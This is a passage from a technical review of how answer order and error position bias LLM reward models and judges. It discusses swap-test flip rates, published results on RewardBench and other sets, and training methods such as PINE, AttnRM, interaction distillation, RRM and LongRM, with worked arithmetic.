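| The same answer wins both times | 50 | 50 |
| The first-listed answer wins both times | 25 | 50 |
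| The second-listed answer wins both times | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 of 200 |

Half of the pairs flip when the order is swapped, yet the answer in first place wins exactly 50% of the time. If f₁ is the share of pairs in which first place wins in both orders, and f₂ the share in which second place does, the flip rate is f₁ + f₂, while the share of first-place wins is ½ + (f₁ − f₂)/2. Preferences for first place on some pairs and second place on others therefore cancel in the share of first-place wins but add up in the flip rate.

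Ordinary accuracy also doesn't show how many pairs flip. Each flipped pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it counts as half correct. If 50 of 100 pairs flip and 40 of the 50 stable pairs are correct, average accuracy is 65%, with 40 points from the stable pairs and 25 from the flipped ones. *ConsistRM* (2026) counts a pair as correct only if the model is right in both orders, which gives 40% here. In the paper's experiments, a standard fine-tuning method improved results under this rule by only 1.4 points.

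Many generative models choose their words partly at random, so some of their choices flip when the answers are swapped even if order has no effect. A model that picks X with probability 0.8 in either order will give different results in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of swap tests. Running each order several times, or switching off the random sampling, separates this noise from a real order effect.

### Flip rates on RewardBench

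Wang and colleagues ran swap tests on chat models from 2024 with random sampling switched off. The table shows accuracy when the better answer is in each position, along with the flip rate, as percentages averaged over the four RewardBench categories.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 36.3 | 66.2 | 27.4 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 29.5 | 76.6 | 39.2 |
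| Qwen-1.5 32B | 74.2 | 74.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 110B | 87.2 | 75.7 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 67.5 | 66.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 78.0 | 76.5 | 10.2 |

The two smallest models favoured the second answer and the largest Qwen-1.5 model favoured the first. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly depended on the better answer's position, because flips in opposite directions cancelled out. In total, 16% of its verdicts flipped, about 8% towards each position.

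The paper gives 48.0% as the highest flip rate in any category, but its table lists 57.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model on Safety. Even 57.4% may be too low, because the model's accuracy on Safety was 17.4% with the better answer first and 82.9% with it second, and a gap of 65.5 points requires at least 65.5% of verdicts to change. If some outputs contained no readable verdict, the flip rate and the accuracy figures could count them differently. The rates for the smallest models are best treated as approximate.

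Newer models built to judge answers can be just as unstable. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several of them with the answers in each dataset's original order, in reverse and in random order. RRM-7B's accuracy on one instruction-following test was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in another, so at least 46% of its verdicts must have changed.

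Order can affect the result in more ways when the list is longer. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) had Qwen3-4B rank several answers in one input and took the top and bottom ones as a preference pair. Reordering the list changed at least one member of the pair 76% of the time on RewardBench 2 and 93% of the time on a set of knowledge questions. Two random rankings of four answers would produce different pairs 92% of the time (11 in 12).

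This instability can enter the training data of other reward models. If a developer lists the answers in random order, the flips add noise to the labels. If the developer always lists one language model's answers first, a preference for the first position favors that model's answers, and a classifier trained on the pairs can learn to prefer that model's style.

A judge with a small average bias can still change its top-ranked answer when the order of its input changes. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reordered the items in the rubrics that judges used to score answers. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest overall bias of the judges tested, but its top-ranked answer changed for 21% to 38% of prompts, because the bias pointed in different directions on different items.

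### Removing order from the computation

Wang and colleagues proposed PINE, a method that makes the verdict independent of answer order without further training. It lets the tokens of each answer attend to the other answer, while keeping the causal mask within each answer. It also assigns the answers new positions instead of using the order in which they are listed. When an answer's tokens attend to other tokens, PINE treats their own answer as the last one. For tokens after both answers, it ranks the answers by the attention they would get without position encoding and places the higher-ranked one nearer to those tokens.

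None of these steps uses the original order, and the word vectors at the bottom of the network don't depend on it either. No layer's output therefore depends on it, so the flip rate is zero by construction.

A model that never flips its verdict when the answers are reordered can still be wrong. On Reasoning pairs, PINE raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B from 78.9% in shuffled order to 87.6%. Over all four categories, however, the gain was only 1.4 points, and Qwen-1.5-72B lost about a point. Averaging over both orders is simpler and did nearly as well overall for the two models compared (65.9% against 66.7%, and 61.3% against 61.5%), though it was 4 to 5 points worse on Reasoning. When judging two answers, PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary run, which is roughly as long as running both orders.

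### A balanced training set that left a bias

*Writing-Zero* shows that using balanced examples is not enough to make a reward model's verdicts balanced. Its generative reward model for Chinese creative writing, built from Qwen3-32B-Base, receives two texts, writes principles and a critique, and then scores each text from 0 to 10.

For the initial fine-tuning, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 preference pairs in both orders and kept the 500 pairs it judged correctly both times. Each pair entered the training set in both orders, so the better text came first in half of the 1,000 examples. The fine-tuned model still tended to give the later text the higher score. *Writing-Zero* doesn't identify the cause. The bias may have come from the base model, which a single pass through 1,000 examples might not have changed much.

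Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model with 1 for scoring the preferred text higher and −1 for scoring it lower, again on data balanced by order. The share of first-place wins gradually moved towards 50%, but it kept fluctuating from batch to batch. To steady it, the team multiplied the training signal for each correct verdict by a weight:

- If the preferred text came first, the weight was the number of second-place wins in the batch divided by half the batch size.
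- If the preferred text came second, the weight was the number of first-place wins divided by half the batch size.

If 40 of the 64 verdicts in a batch favour the first-listed text and 24 favour the second, a correct verdict for a first-listed text gets a weight of 24/32 = 0.75 and a correct verdict for a second-listed text gets 40/32 = 1.25. The update therefore pushes the model back towards the second place. When each place wins 32 times, both weights are 1. The weighting visibly reduced the fluctuation, but the move towards 50% had already happened without it.

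However, the share of first-place wins is weak evidence about individual verdicts. The finished model matched 57.5% of the labels on its main writing test. If that accuracy held in both orders, the flip rate could be anything from zero to 85%. At the upper limit, the model would be right in both orders on 15% of pairs and right in only one order on the other 85%, split evenly between the two orders, which also gives 15% + 42.5% = 57.5%. A swap test would measure the actual flip rate.

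### Reasoning models and the last answer

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, report that models trained to reason at length before answering prefer the last option. They placed the better of two answers first or last in four preference datasets. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer last |
|---|---|---|
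| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| R1-70b (reasoning model) | 69.3 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 72.8 |

They suggest that the models learned this preference from their training data. Training examples for reasoning models typically put a long chain of reasoning before the answer, so a model may treat an earlier option as an intermediate step and a later one as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two options, and the DeepSeek models favoured the later option more strongly.

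The insertion shows that the models respond to signs of reflection, but it's weaker evidence about why they prefer the last option without such a phrase. "Wait" often introduces a correction in ordinary writing, so it may cast doubt on the answer before it. Inserting a neutral sentence of the same length would help test this.

Comparing models also gives mixed evidence. R1-70b, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning examples, fits the explanation. On one dataset, Llama 3.3 was right 90% of the time when the better answer came first and 65% when it came last, while R1-70b was right 61% and 72% of the time, respectively. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had by far the strongest preference for the last answer. Wang, Lou and colleagues attribute this to training data shared among DeepSeek models.

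On factual questions with ten options, the preference for later options disappeared or reversed. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in chemistry was 92% with the correct option first and 91% with it last, while DeepSeek-V3's was 57% and 37%. A general habit of treating later options as conclusions would not produce that reversal. Telling the models to pay equal attention to all options changed average accuracy by no more than 2 points, whether the correct option was first or last.

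### Classifiers and lists inside the prompt

A classifier can respond to order if the prompt itself contains a list. Fein and colleagues gave five classifier reward models a question with four options and scored each option as a separate response to the same prompt. They moved the correct option to different places in the list and recorded how often it got the highest score.

In the multiple-choice version, each option had a letter, and a response took the form "The answer is B", followed by the option. Moving an option also changed its letter, so a preference for the first position could have been a preference for the letter A. The free-form version avoided this problem because the prompt listed the options in a sentence and the response contained only the option, so the response's wording stayed the same wherever the option appeared.

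The table averages results over four test sets of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four places, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the first and last places, both in percentage points. "After" means after the researchers applied a correction to the finished models.

| Reward model | Multiple-choice spread, before | After | Free-form gap, before | After |
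|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 22.3 | 6.4 | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

On average, DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the other four models favoured the first over the last. The size of the gap varied widely between subjects. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the free-form gap was 24.3 points on primary-school mathematics and zero on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

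DeBERTa is a relative of BERT and has no causal mask, so the mask can't be necessary for this effect. It was also by far the weakest model, with 26.4% accuracy on RewardBench 2, compared with 70% to 89% for the others. A model that can seldom identify the right answer has little besides surface cues on which to base its scores.

The correction assumes that information about the option's place lies along one direction in the final hidden state. For the free-form version, Fein and colleagues averaged the final hidden states for prompts with the correct option first, did the same for prompts with it last, and took the difference as that direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed it from every hidden state h before the linear layer computed the score:

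h_new = h − (p · h)p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The multiple-choice version removes several directions like p, one for each position.

This worked well for DeBERTa in the multiple-choice version but removed only a small part of the effect in the newer models, apparently because most of their order effect doesn't lie along the directions the correction removes. The paper's discussion lists the small Qwen model among those that improved significantly in both versions, but its table shows no significant improvement in the multiple-choice version. The correction reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

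### The order of answers and the place of an error

Swapping two answers changes their order but leaves any error in the same place within its answer. A preference for the last answer is therefore not evidence that errors late in an answer weigh more.

Suppose a generative model adds 1 point to whichever answer comes last and subtracts 2 points for an error anywhere in an answer. It has an order effect but penalizes early and late errors equally. Another model might give no bonus for order but subtract 0.5 points for an early error and 2 for a late one. When comparing a clean answer with a faulty copy, it picks the clean one in both orders, so its flip rate is zero even though it weights late errors four times as heavily as early ones.

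The two effects ran in opposite directions in the Skywork classifiers. The version tested by Huang and colleagues caught late errors more often, while a later version built on the same Llama model favoured the first option in a list. The two versions had different training data, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it illustrates how poorly one effect predicts the other.

When answers share one input, the effect of an error's position within its answer can mix with the effect of that answer's position in the input. This complicates results such as GPT-4o's weakness on errors in the middle of a response. A test could separate the two effects by placing an error at the start, middle or end of one copy of an answer and listing that copy both first and last. If accuracy varies with the error's place in the answer in the same way for both orders, the effect depends on position within the answer.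 If the place in the answer where accuracy is lowest changes when the answers are swapped, the effect depends on the error's position in the whole input.

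## Training methods that make reward models use the whole input

Researchers have tried to make reward models use more of their input by adding terms to the loss, building new kinds of training pairs, and training on longer texts. Most of these methods are for reward models that give too little weight to the prompt or to long documents supplied with it. They could also affect how a reward model treats early errors in a response, but the published experiments mostly measure overall accuracy or the quality of language models trained using the reward model's scores.

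### AttnRM

Dou and colleagues designed AttnRM to increase the scoring token's attention to the conversation before the response. A language model first marks which of the ten segments of each long conversation matter for judging the two responses. During training, the loss uses the match scores between the scoring token's query vector and the key vectors of the marked tokens. With Z for the average of these scores over tokens and layers, and J for roughly their standard deviation across tokens, the loss for a pair is

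L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − β × Z + γ × J

Z and J are averages over the two responses, and β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2 in the main experiments. The Z term rewards attention to the marked segments. The J term penalises uneven attention, because a model could otherwise raise Z by concentrating on a few tokens that are useful only in the training data.

The published formula uses the match scores before the softmax, so a model could raise Z by adding the same amount to every match score, without attending any more to the relevant segments. For example, match scores of 1 and 3 give attention weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and so do scores of 3 and 5. Elsewhere the paper describes these quantities as softmax attention, so the code may differ from the formula.

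Attending more to the conversation also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it to compare the responses. Anything the shared conversation adds equally to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the ordinary part of the loss still has to train the model to check each response against the conversation.

Dou and colleagues tested the method by starting from Llama 3.1 8B and training reward models on HH-RLHF and on a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one language model against AttnRM and another against a standard reward model, then had GPT-4o compare their answers to 100 prompts per task. The last two columns leave out ties, and the intervals are calculated from the number of remaining comparisons.

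| Task | Wins, ties and losses for AttnRM | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36, 44, 20 | 64% | 52–77% |
| Helpfulness | 38, 40, 22 | 63% | 51–76% |
| Summarisation | 62, 9, 29 | 68% | 59–78% |

AttnRM did best on summarisation, where the prompt contains the whole post and nobody can check a summary without reading it. Its advantage was less clear against WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and doesn't target attention. AttnRM won 47 summarisation comparisons against WARM and lost 42, a difference that could easily be chance.

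On four preference test sets that differed from the training data, AttnRM raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 60.7%. WARM, which does not target attention, reached 60.1%, about two thirds of that gain.

Marking relevant segments seems to matter less than the attention terms themselves. When the loss rewarded attention to the whole conversation, AttnRM still won 57.5% of decided comparisons on prompts from HH-RLHF and 62.8% on prompts from other datasets. It won 63.8% and 65.1% when GPT-4o marked the segments, and 62.6% and 62.8% when the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. Each figure comes from about 200 prompts, many of them ties, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

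Dou and colleagues also scored their two edited conversations with AttnRM. When the user's question changed from plant-based diets to environmental impact, the old answer's score fell from 2.89 to 1.57, whereas the standard model's score had barely changed. In the other conversation, the gaming laptop answer scored 1.37 and 1.41 in the two versions, which makes sense because gaming laptops didn't suit the user's needs in either. These examples are encouraging but hand-picked. The RPR test of reversed preferences would be a better check, but the published result covers only the standard model.

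AttnRM's extra terms cover only the conversation, so there is no direct reason to expect it to detect early errors in a response better. If attention to the conversation rises, less is left for the response.

### Interaction distillation

Zang trains a reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller teacher model, DeBERTa-large, which has no causal mask. Zang first fine-tunes the teacher on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither.

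The teacher reads both members of a preference pair, each with its prompt, as one input. Its attention map has four parts: attention within the chosen text, attention within the rejected text, and attention from each text to the other. The reward model processes the two texts separately as usual, but the training code also uses its query and key vectors to compute four corresponding maps without the mask. The loss is

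L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + η × D

where D is the average distance between the teacher's maps and the reward model's. Performance was stable for values of η from 0.4 to 1.

Training takes about 5% more time per batch and 3% more GPU memory. Scoring takes no extra time or memory, because the developer discards the teacher after training.

Zang compared language models trained against the two kinds of reward model, using GPT-4o as the judge and averaging results over five rounds of 100 prompts. Of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, the models trained with interaction distillation won 60.7% on helpfulness, 65.6% on harmlessness and 62.0% on summarisation. With interaction distillation, the reward model's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.2% on RewardBench's Reasoning pairs and from 50.0% to 54.6% on Chat-Hard.

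These gains don't show that the teacher's attention is a sound target. The reward model still has its causal mask when it scores a response, so an early token can't use later context. The unmasked maps are used only to compute the loss, and they can affect the score only by changing the query and key vectors and the layers that produce them.

Zang got the best results by matching only the last layer's attention map. The score depends on the scoring token's final hidden state, so in that layer only the scoring token's own attention affects the score. Matching the rest of the map can help only by improving the layers below.

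The maps also can't match exactly, because the method applies a separate softmax to each map. If a token in the teacher gives 60% of its attention to its own text and 40% to the other, the corresponding weights in the reward model add up to 100% for each text. The two models also split text into different tokens, and the main description of the method doesn't explain how the tokens are aligned.

Zang's comparison of teachers gives the best evidence on what helps. With a DeBERTa teacher without SNLI training, the reward model scored 56.2% on the harmlessness part of the RMB benchmark and 56.8% on the helpfulness part, about the same as the standard reward model (56.6% and 56.7%). That teacher has bidirectional attention, so the result counts against the idea that the lack of it is the main defect. A BERT teacher with SNLI training did about as well as a DeBERTa teacher with SNLI training.

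Training on SNLI may teach a model to match related words across two texts, which could help a reward model compare a response with its prompt. But it doesn't teach the model which of two essays is better or which paragraph contains a mistake. *LongRM*, a study of reward models with long inputs, found that tokens with a large gradient-based influence on a model's output often received little attention, which is another reason to be cautious about attention targets.

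A useful control would replace the teacher's attention maps with uniform attention. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from restricting the reward model's attention during training, whatever the target. Restriction alone may have some effect, since the reward model trained with the untuned teacher still won 54.1% of decided comparisons on helpfulness and 61.3% on harmlessness.

Zang reports results of the masking test that motivated the method only for the standard model. Repeating the test after distillation would help, but inserting errors early in the text would show more directly whether the new model catches them.

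### RRM: responses paired with the wrong prompts

In ordinary preference data, both responses answer the prompt, so a reward model can often predict the label from features such as length or formatting without using the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) weakens this shortcut by adding training pairs that include responses written for other prompts. A response to the given prompt is always labeled better than a response to another prompt, even if the first was rejected in its original pair. Two responses to other prompts are labeled a tie.

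Suppose a dataset contains two questions. For "What is the capital of France?", the chosen answer is "Paris" in bold and the rejected one is "Lyon" in plain text. For "Which planet is the largest?", the chosen answer is "Jupiter" in bold and the rejected one is "Mars" in plain text. A model that always prefers bold text gets both pairs right. The method can build the following pairs for the question about France:

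| Responses | Label | Result for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris** and Lyon (original pair) | Paris | Wins |
| **Paris** and Mars | Paris | Wins |
| **Paris** and **Jupiter** | Paris | Both are bold |
| Lyon and **Jupiter** | Lyon | Loses |
| Lyon and Mars | Lyon | Neither is bold |
| **Jupiter** and Mars | Tie | Ties |

In the five added pairs, bold text wins once, loses once and ties once, so it doesn't predict the label in those pairs. It still has an advantage in the full set because the original pair remains.

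The actual method borrows responses from two other prompts, which adds 14 pairs for every original one, eight with a winner and six ties. Many of these are too easy to teach the model much, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the added pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs they checked passed this filter, which increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The ordinary model's predictions were therefore clearly off on roughly a third of the pairs checked.

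The experiments used Gemma-2-9b-it as a generative reward model that takes both responses as input and outputs "A" or "B". The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| With added pairs | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The improvement came from Chat-Hard and Safety, while Reasoning fell by 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding are less affected by features unrelated to the prompt, which would explain a small gain in Reasoning but not a loss.

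The tie labels may partly explain the loss. Suppose the prompt asks for a recipe, and the two responses are a correct proof and a proof with a mistake, both taken from other prompts. The method labels them a tie, which teaches the model to ignore a mistake that doesn't depend on the prompt. If the model also learns to ignore such mistakes in responses that fit the prompt, it could become worse at detecting errors. Comparing Reasoning accuracy after training with and without the ties would test this.

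The new reward model also produced better language models. Liu and colleagues labelled sampled responses with each reward model and used them for DPO training. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4, the length-corrected win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with the new one. When the reward models instead picked the best of 64 responses, the rates were 40.5% and 62.8%, and the new model's picks were shorter, averaging 1,770 characters compared with 2,992. Leaving out the ties lowered the DPO win rate only slightly, to 51.7%.

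In one experiment, Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. An ordinary reward model then favoured candidates with this phrase, and the model trained with added pairs favoured them less. The experiment tested a useless phrase in a fixed place, so it doesn't show whether the method changes sensitivity to errors at different positions.

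The added pairs also teach the model a fairly coarse use of the prompt. It can reject "Jupiter" as the capital of France by checking the topic, but that check won't identify a snack that is unsafe for a user with a peanut allergy. In a long conversation, the last message is often enough to establish the topic, so training on these pairs does little to make the model use earlier turns.

In *DARM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to preserve finer sensitivity to the prompt by changing the loss. They argue that a reward model learns to neglect the prompt when it is trained on pairs in which the quality of the responses hardly depends on it. They add a term that maximises the conditional mutual information between the prompt and the predicted score, given the response, which measures how much a fixed response's score depends on the prompt. For the response "Paris", this is zero if the score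 is the same for every question. They report more accurate scores than strong baselines on familiar and unfamiliar data.

Such a term could reward the wrong kind of sensitivity, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would increase the term without changing the ranking of responses to any prompt.

### Training on long contexts

*LongRM* (October 2025) deals with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens of documents, code or other material. Its test set, Long-RewardBench, has 1,000 pairwise comparisons and 900 items that require ranking two to four responses. The tasks include answering questions about documents, summarising, citing sources and debugging code.

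Existing generative reward models did badly on a preliminary version of the comparisons. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B was almost perfect on questions about single documents of under 1,000 tokens, but all four models in this experiment fell below 50% at 4,000 tokens. Stretching a reward model's position encoding to cover longer inputs, or simply fine-tuning the model on long texts, improved results on long inputs but lowered accuracy on RewardBench.

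*LongRM* therefore proposes a recipe with two stages:

1. A strong language model receives only the passages needed to judge the responses and writes a judgement. The researchers then add back irrelevant passages until the context reaches the target length, and fine-tune the reward model to write the same judgement from the long version.
2. Several existing reward models score each response separately and explain their scores. A majority vote determines which judgements are consistent, and a variant of DPO trains the model to prefer these over inconsistent ones.

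The first stage produces reliable labels for long inputs without any model having to judge them at full length. Training an 8-billion-parameter model through both stages takes less than 4 billion tokens and can be done within 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent by context length, in thousands of tokens. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
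|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, before | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, after | 65.4 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.6 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after | 62.7 | 52.4 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 60.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 87.0 |
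| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |

Much of the improvement probably comes from getting the models to produce a usable verdict. A model that guesses is right half the time, so an accuracy of 0.8% points to missing or unreadable verdicts rather than poor judgement. *LongRM* attributes scores below chance largely to errors in the output format. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the three trained models score only slightly above or below chance.

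The high scores at 128,000 tokens are above chance, but they don't mean that longer inputs are easier, because the mix of tasks changes with length. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores also rise in the same way without this training. Comparisons within a column are therefore more informative than comparisons along a row.

The recipe mostly preserved performance on short inputs. RewardBench accuracy stayed at about 84% for Con-J and rose from 70.6% to 73.1% for Llama, but fell from 81.5% to 78.1% for Qwen3-8B.

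Classifier reward models gained less. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the new data with the Bradley-Terry loss, improved from 50.1% to 52.4% over the whole benchmark. Its pairwise accuracy, weighted by the number of test items, hardly changed (71.9% before and 72.1% after), so almost all of the gain came from the ranking tasks. Even before this training, the classifier did better overall than the best generative model did after training (43.9%). The classifier's small gain agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that longer training responses helped generative models but not classifiers.

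The researchers also used the trained Con-J model to select training examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama's average score on a set of long-context tasks rose slightly, from 35.0 to 35.9, whereas selecting examples with the original Con-J lowered it to 34.6.

Long-RewardBench varies the length of the prompt rather than the response, and it doesn't report accuracy by the position of the decisive passage. A model could improve at every length and still miss evidence in the middle of a document. This would be easy to study because the data recipe identifies the decisive passages before adding the rest. Researchers could put the same passages at the start, middle or end of the added text and compare the results.

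### Keeping the scored input short

*S2L-RM* (2024) avoids giving the reward model long inputs. It requires a reference response as a factual standard. A separate verifier compares each candidate with this reference and keeps only those that are close enough. An ordinary short-context reward model then scores each remaining candidate from a short version of the question, the reference and the candidate. Preliminary experiments indicate that the method can label preferences accurately for long-context tasks.

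For example, suppose a user supplies a company's 300-page annual report and asks why profits fell. The reference answer is that fuel costs rose. The verifier can reject a candidate that attributes the drop to falling sales. The reward model can then compare the clarity of the remaining candidates without receiving the report, so the position of the relevant page no longer affects the comparison.

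The method's weakness is that the verifier may reject a candidate with the right explanation if the model that wrote the reference overlooked an important page. The position effect would then come from that model instead of the reward model. The method also shortens only the prompt, so a reward model that misses early errors in an 8,000-token response would still miss them, unless the verifier caught them first.

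### Spreading the decisive difference evenly

A more direct remedy would be to train a reward model on pairs whose decisive difference falls equally often in every part of the text. Dou and colleagues considered this for conversations but judged that spreading the relevant information evenly would take many resources and often be impractical. None of the methods above does this, and no one appears to have published a trial of it with reward models.

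The objection about cost is weaker for errors in responses, because a language model can insert them anywhere. Huang and colleagues built the 7,200 pairs of their needle test from only 800 long responses, with errors that cover each response length evenly. A developer could build training pairs the same way.

Errors can be spread evenly by relative depth in the response but unevenly by distance from the start. If responses range from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and have one error per 1,000 tokens, all of them have an error in the first 1,000 tokens, but only the longest have one between tokens 7,000 and 8,000. The training set also has to include long responses, because balanced errors in 500-token responses would never train the model to use information from several thousand tokens back.

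These pairs would work best added to ordinary preference data, from which the model learns about tone, completeness and other general qualities. They may also need extra weight, for example through NormBT, because responses that differ in one sentence tend to produce small updates. The final test should use errors from another source, preferably naturally occurring ones, in case the model has only learned to recognise inserted sentences.

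Balanced pairs for conversations would also need to vary where the deciding information appears. For example, a user might mention either a peanut allergy or a love of peanuts, and the model would choose between a snack recipe with peanuts and one without. The preferred recipe depends on what the user said, so the model can't choose correctly from the recipes alone. Putting the sentence about peanuts in each of the user's turns equally often would train the model to use early and late turns alike.

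Reweighting existing data takes less work. AttnRM already has labels for the relevant segments of each conversation. Suppose the decisive segment is in the first half of the conversation in 2,000 pairs and in the second half in 8,000. Multiplying the loss by 2.5 for the early pairs and 0.625 for the late ones gives each group a total weight of 5,000. This adds noise because a few pairs count for much more. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 10,000 weighted pairs carry about as much information as 6,400 equally weighted ones.

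Whichever option a developer chooses, they should measure the score gap D(p) at each position before and after training. Suppose that before training, an early error lowers the score by 0.2 and a late one by 1.0. If the drops after training are 0.9 and 1.0, the model has learned to penalise early errors. If both are 0.2, the position effect is also gone, but only because the model has become worse at catching late errors.
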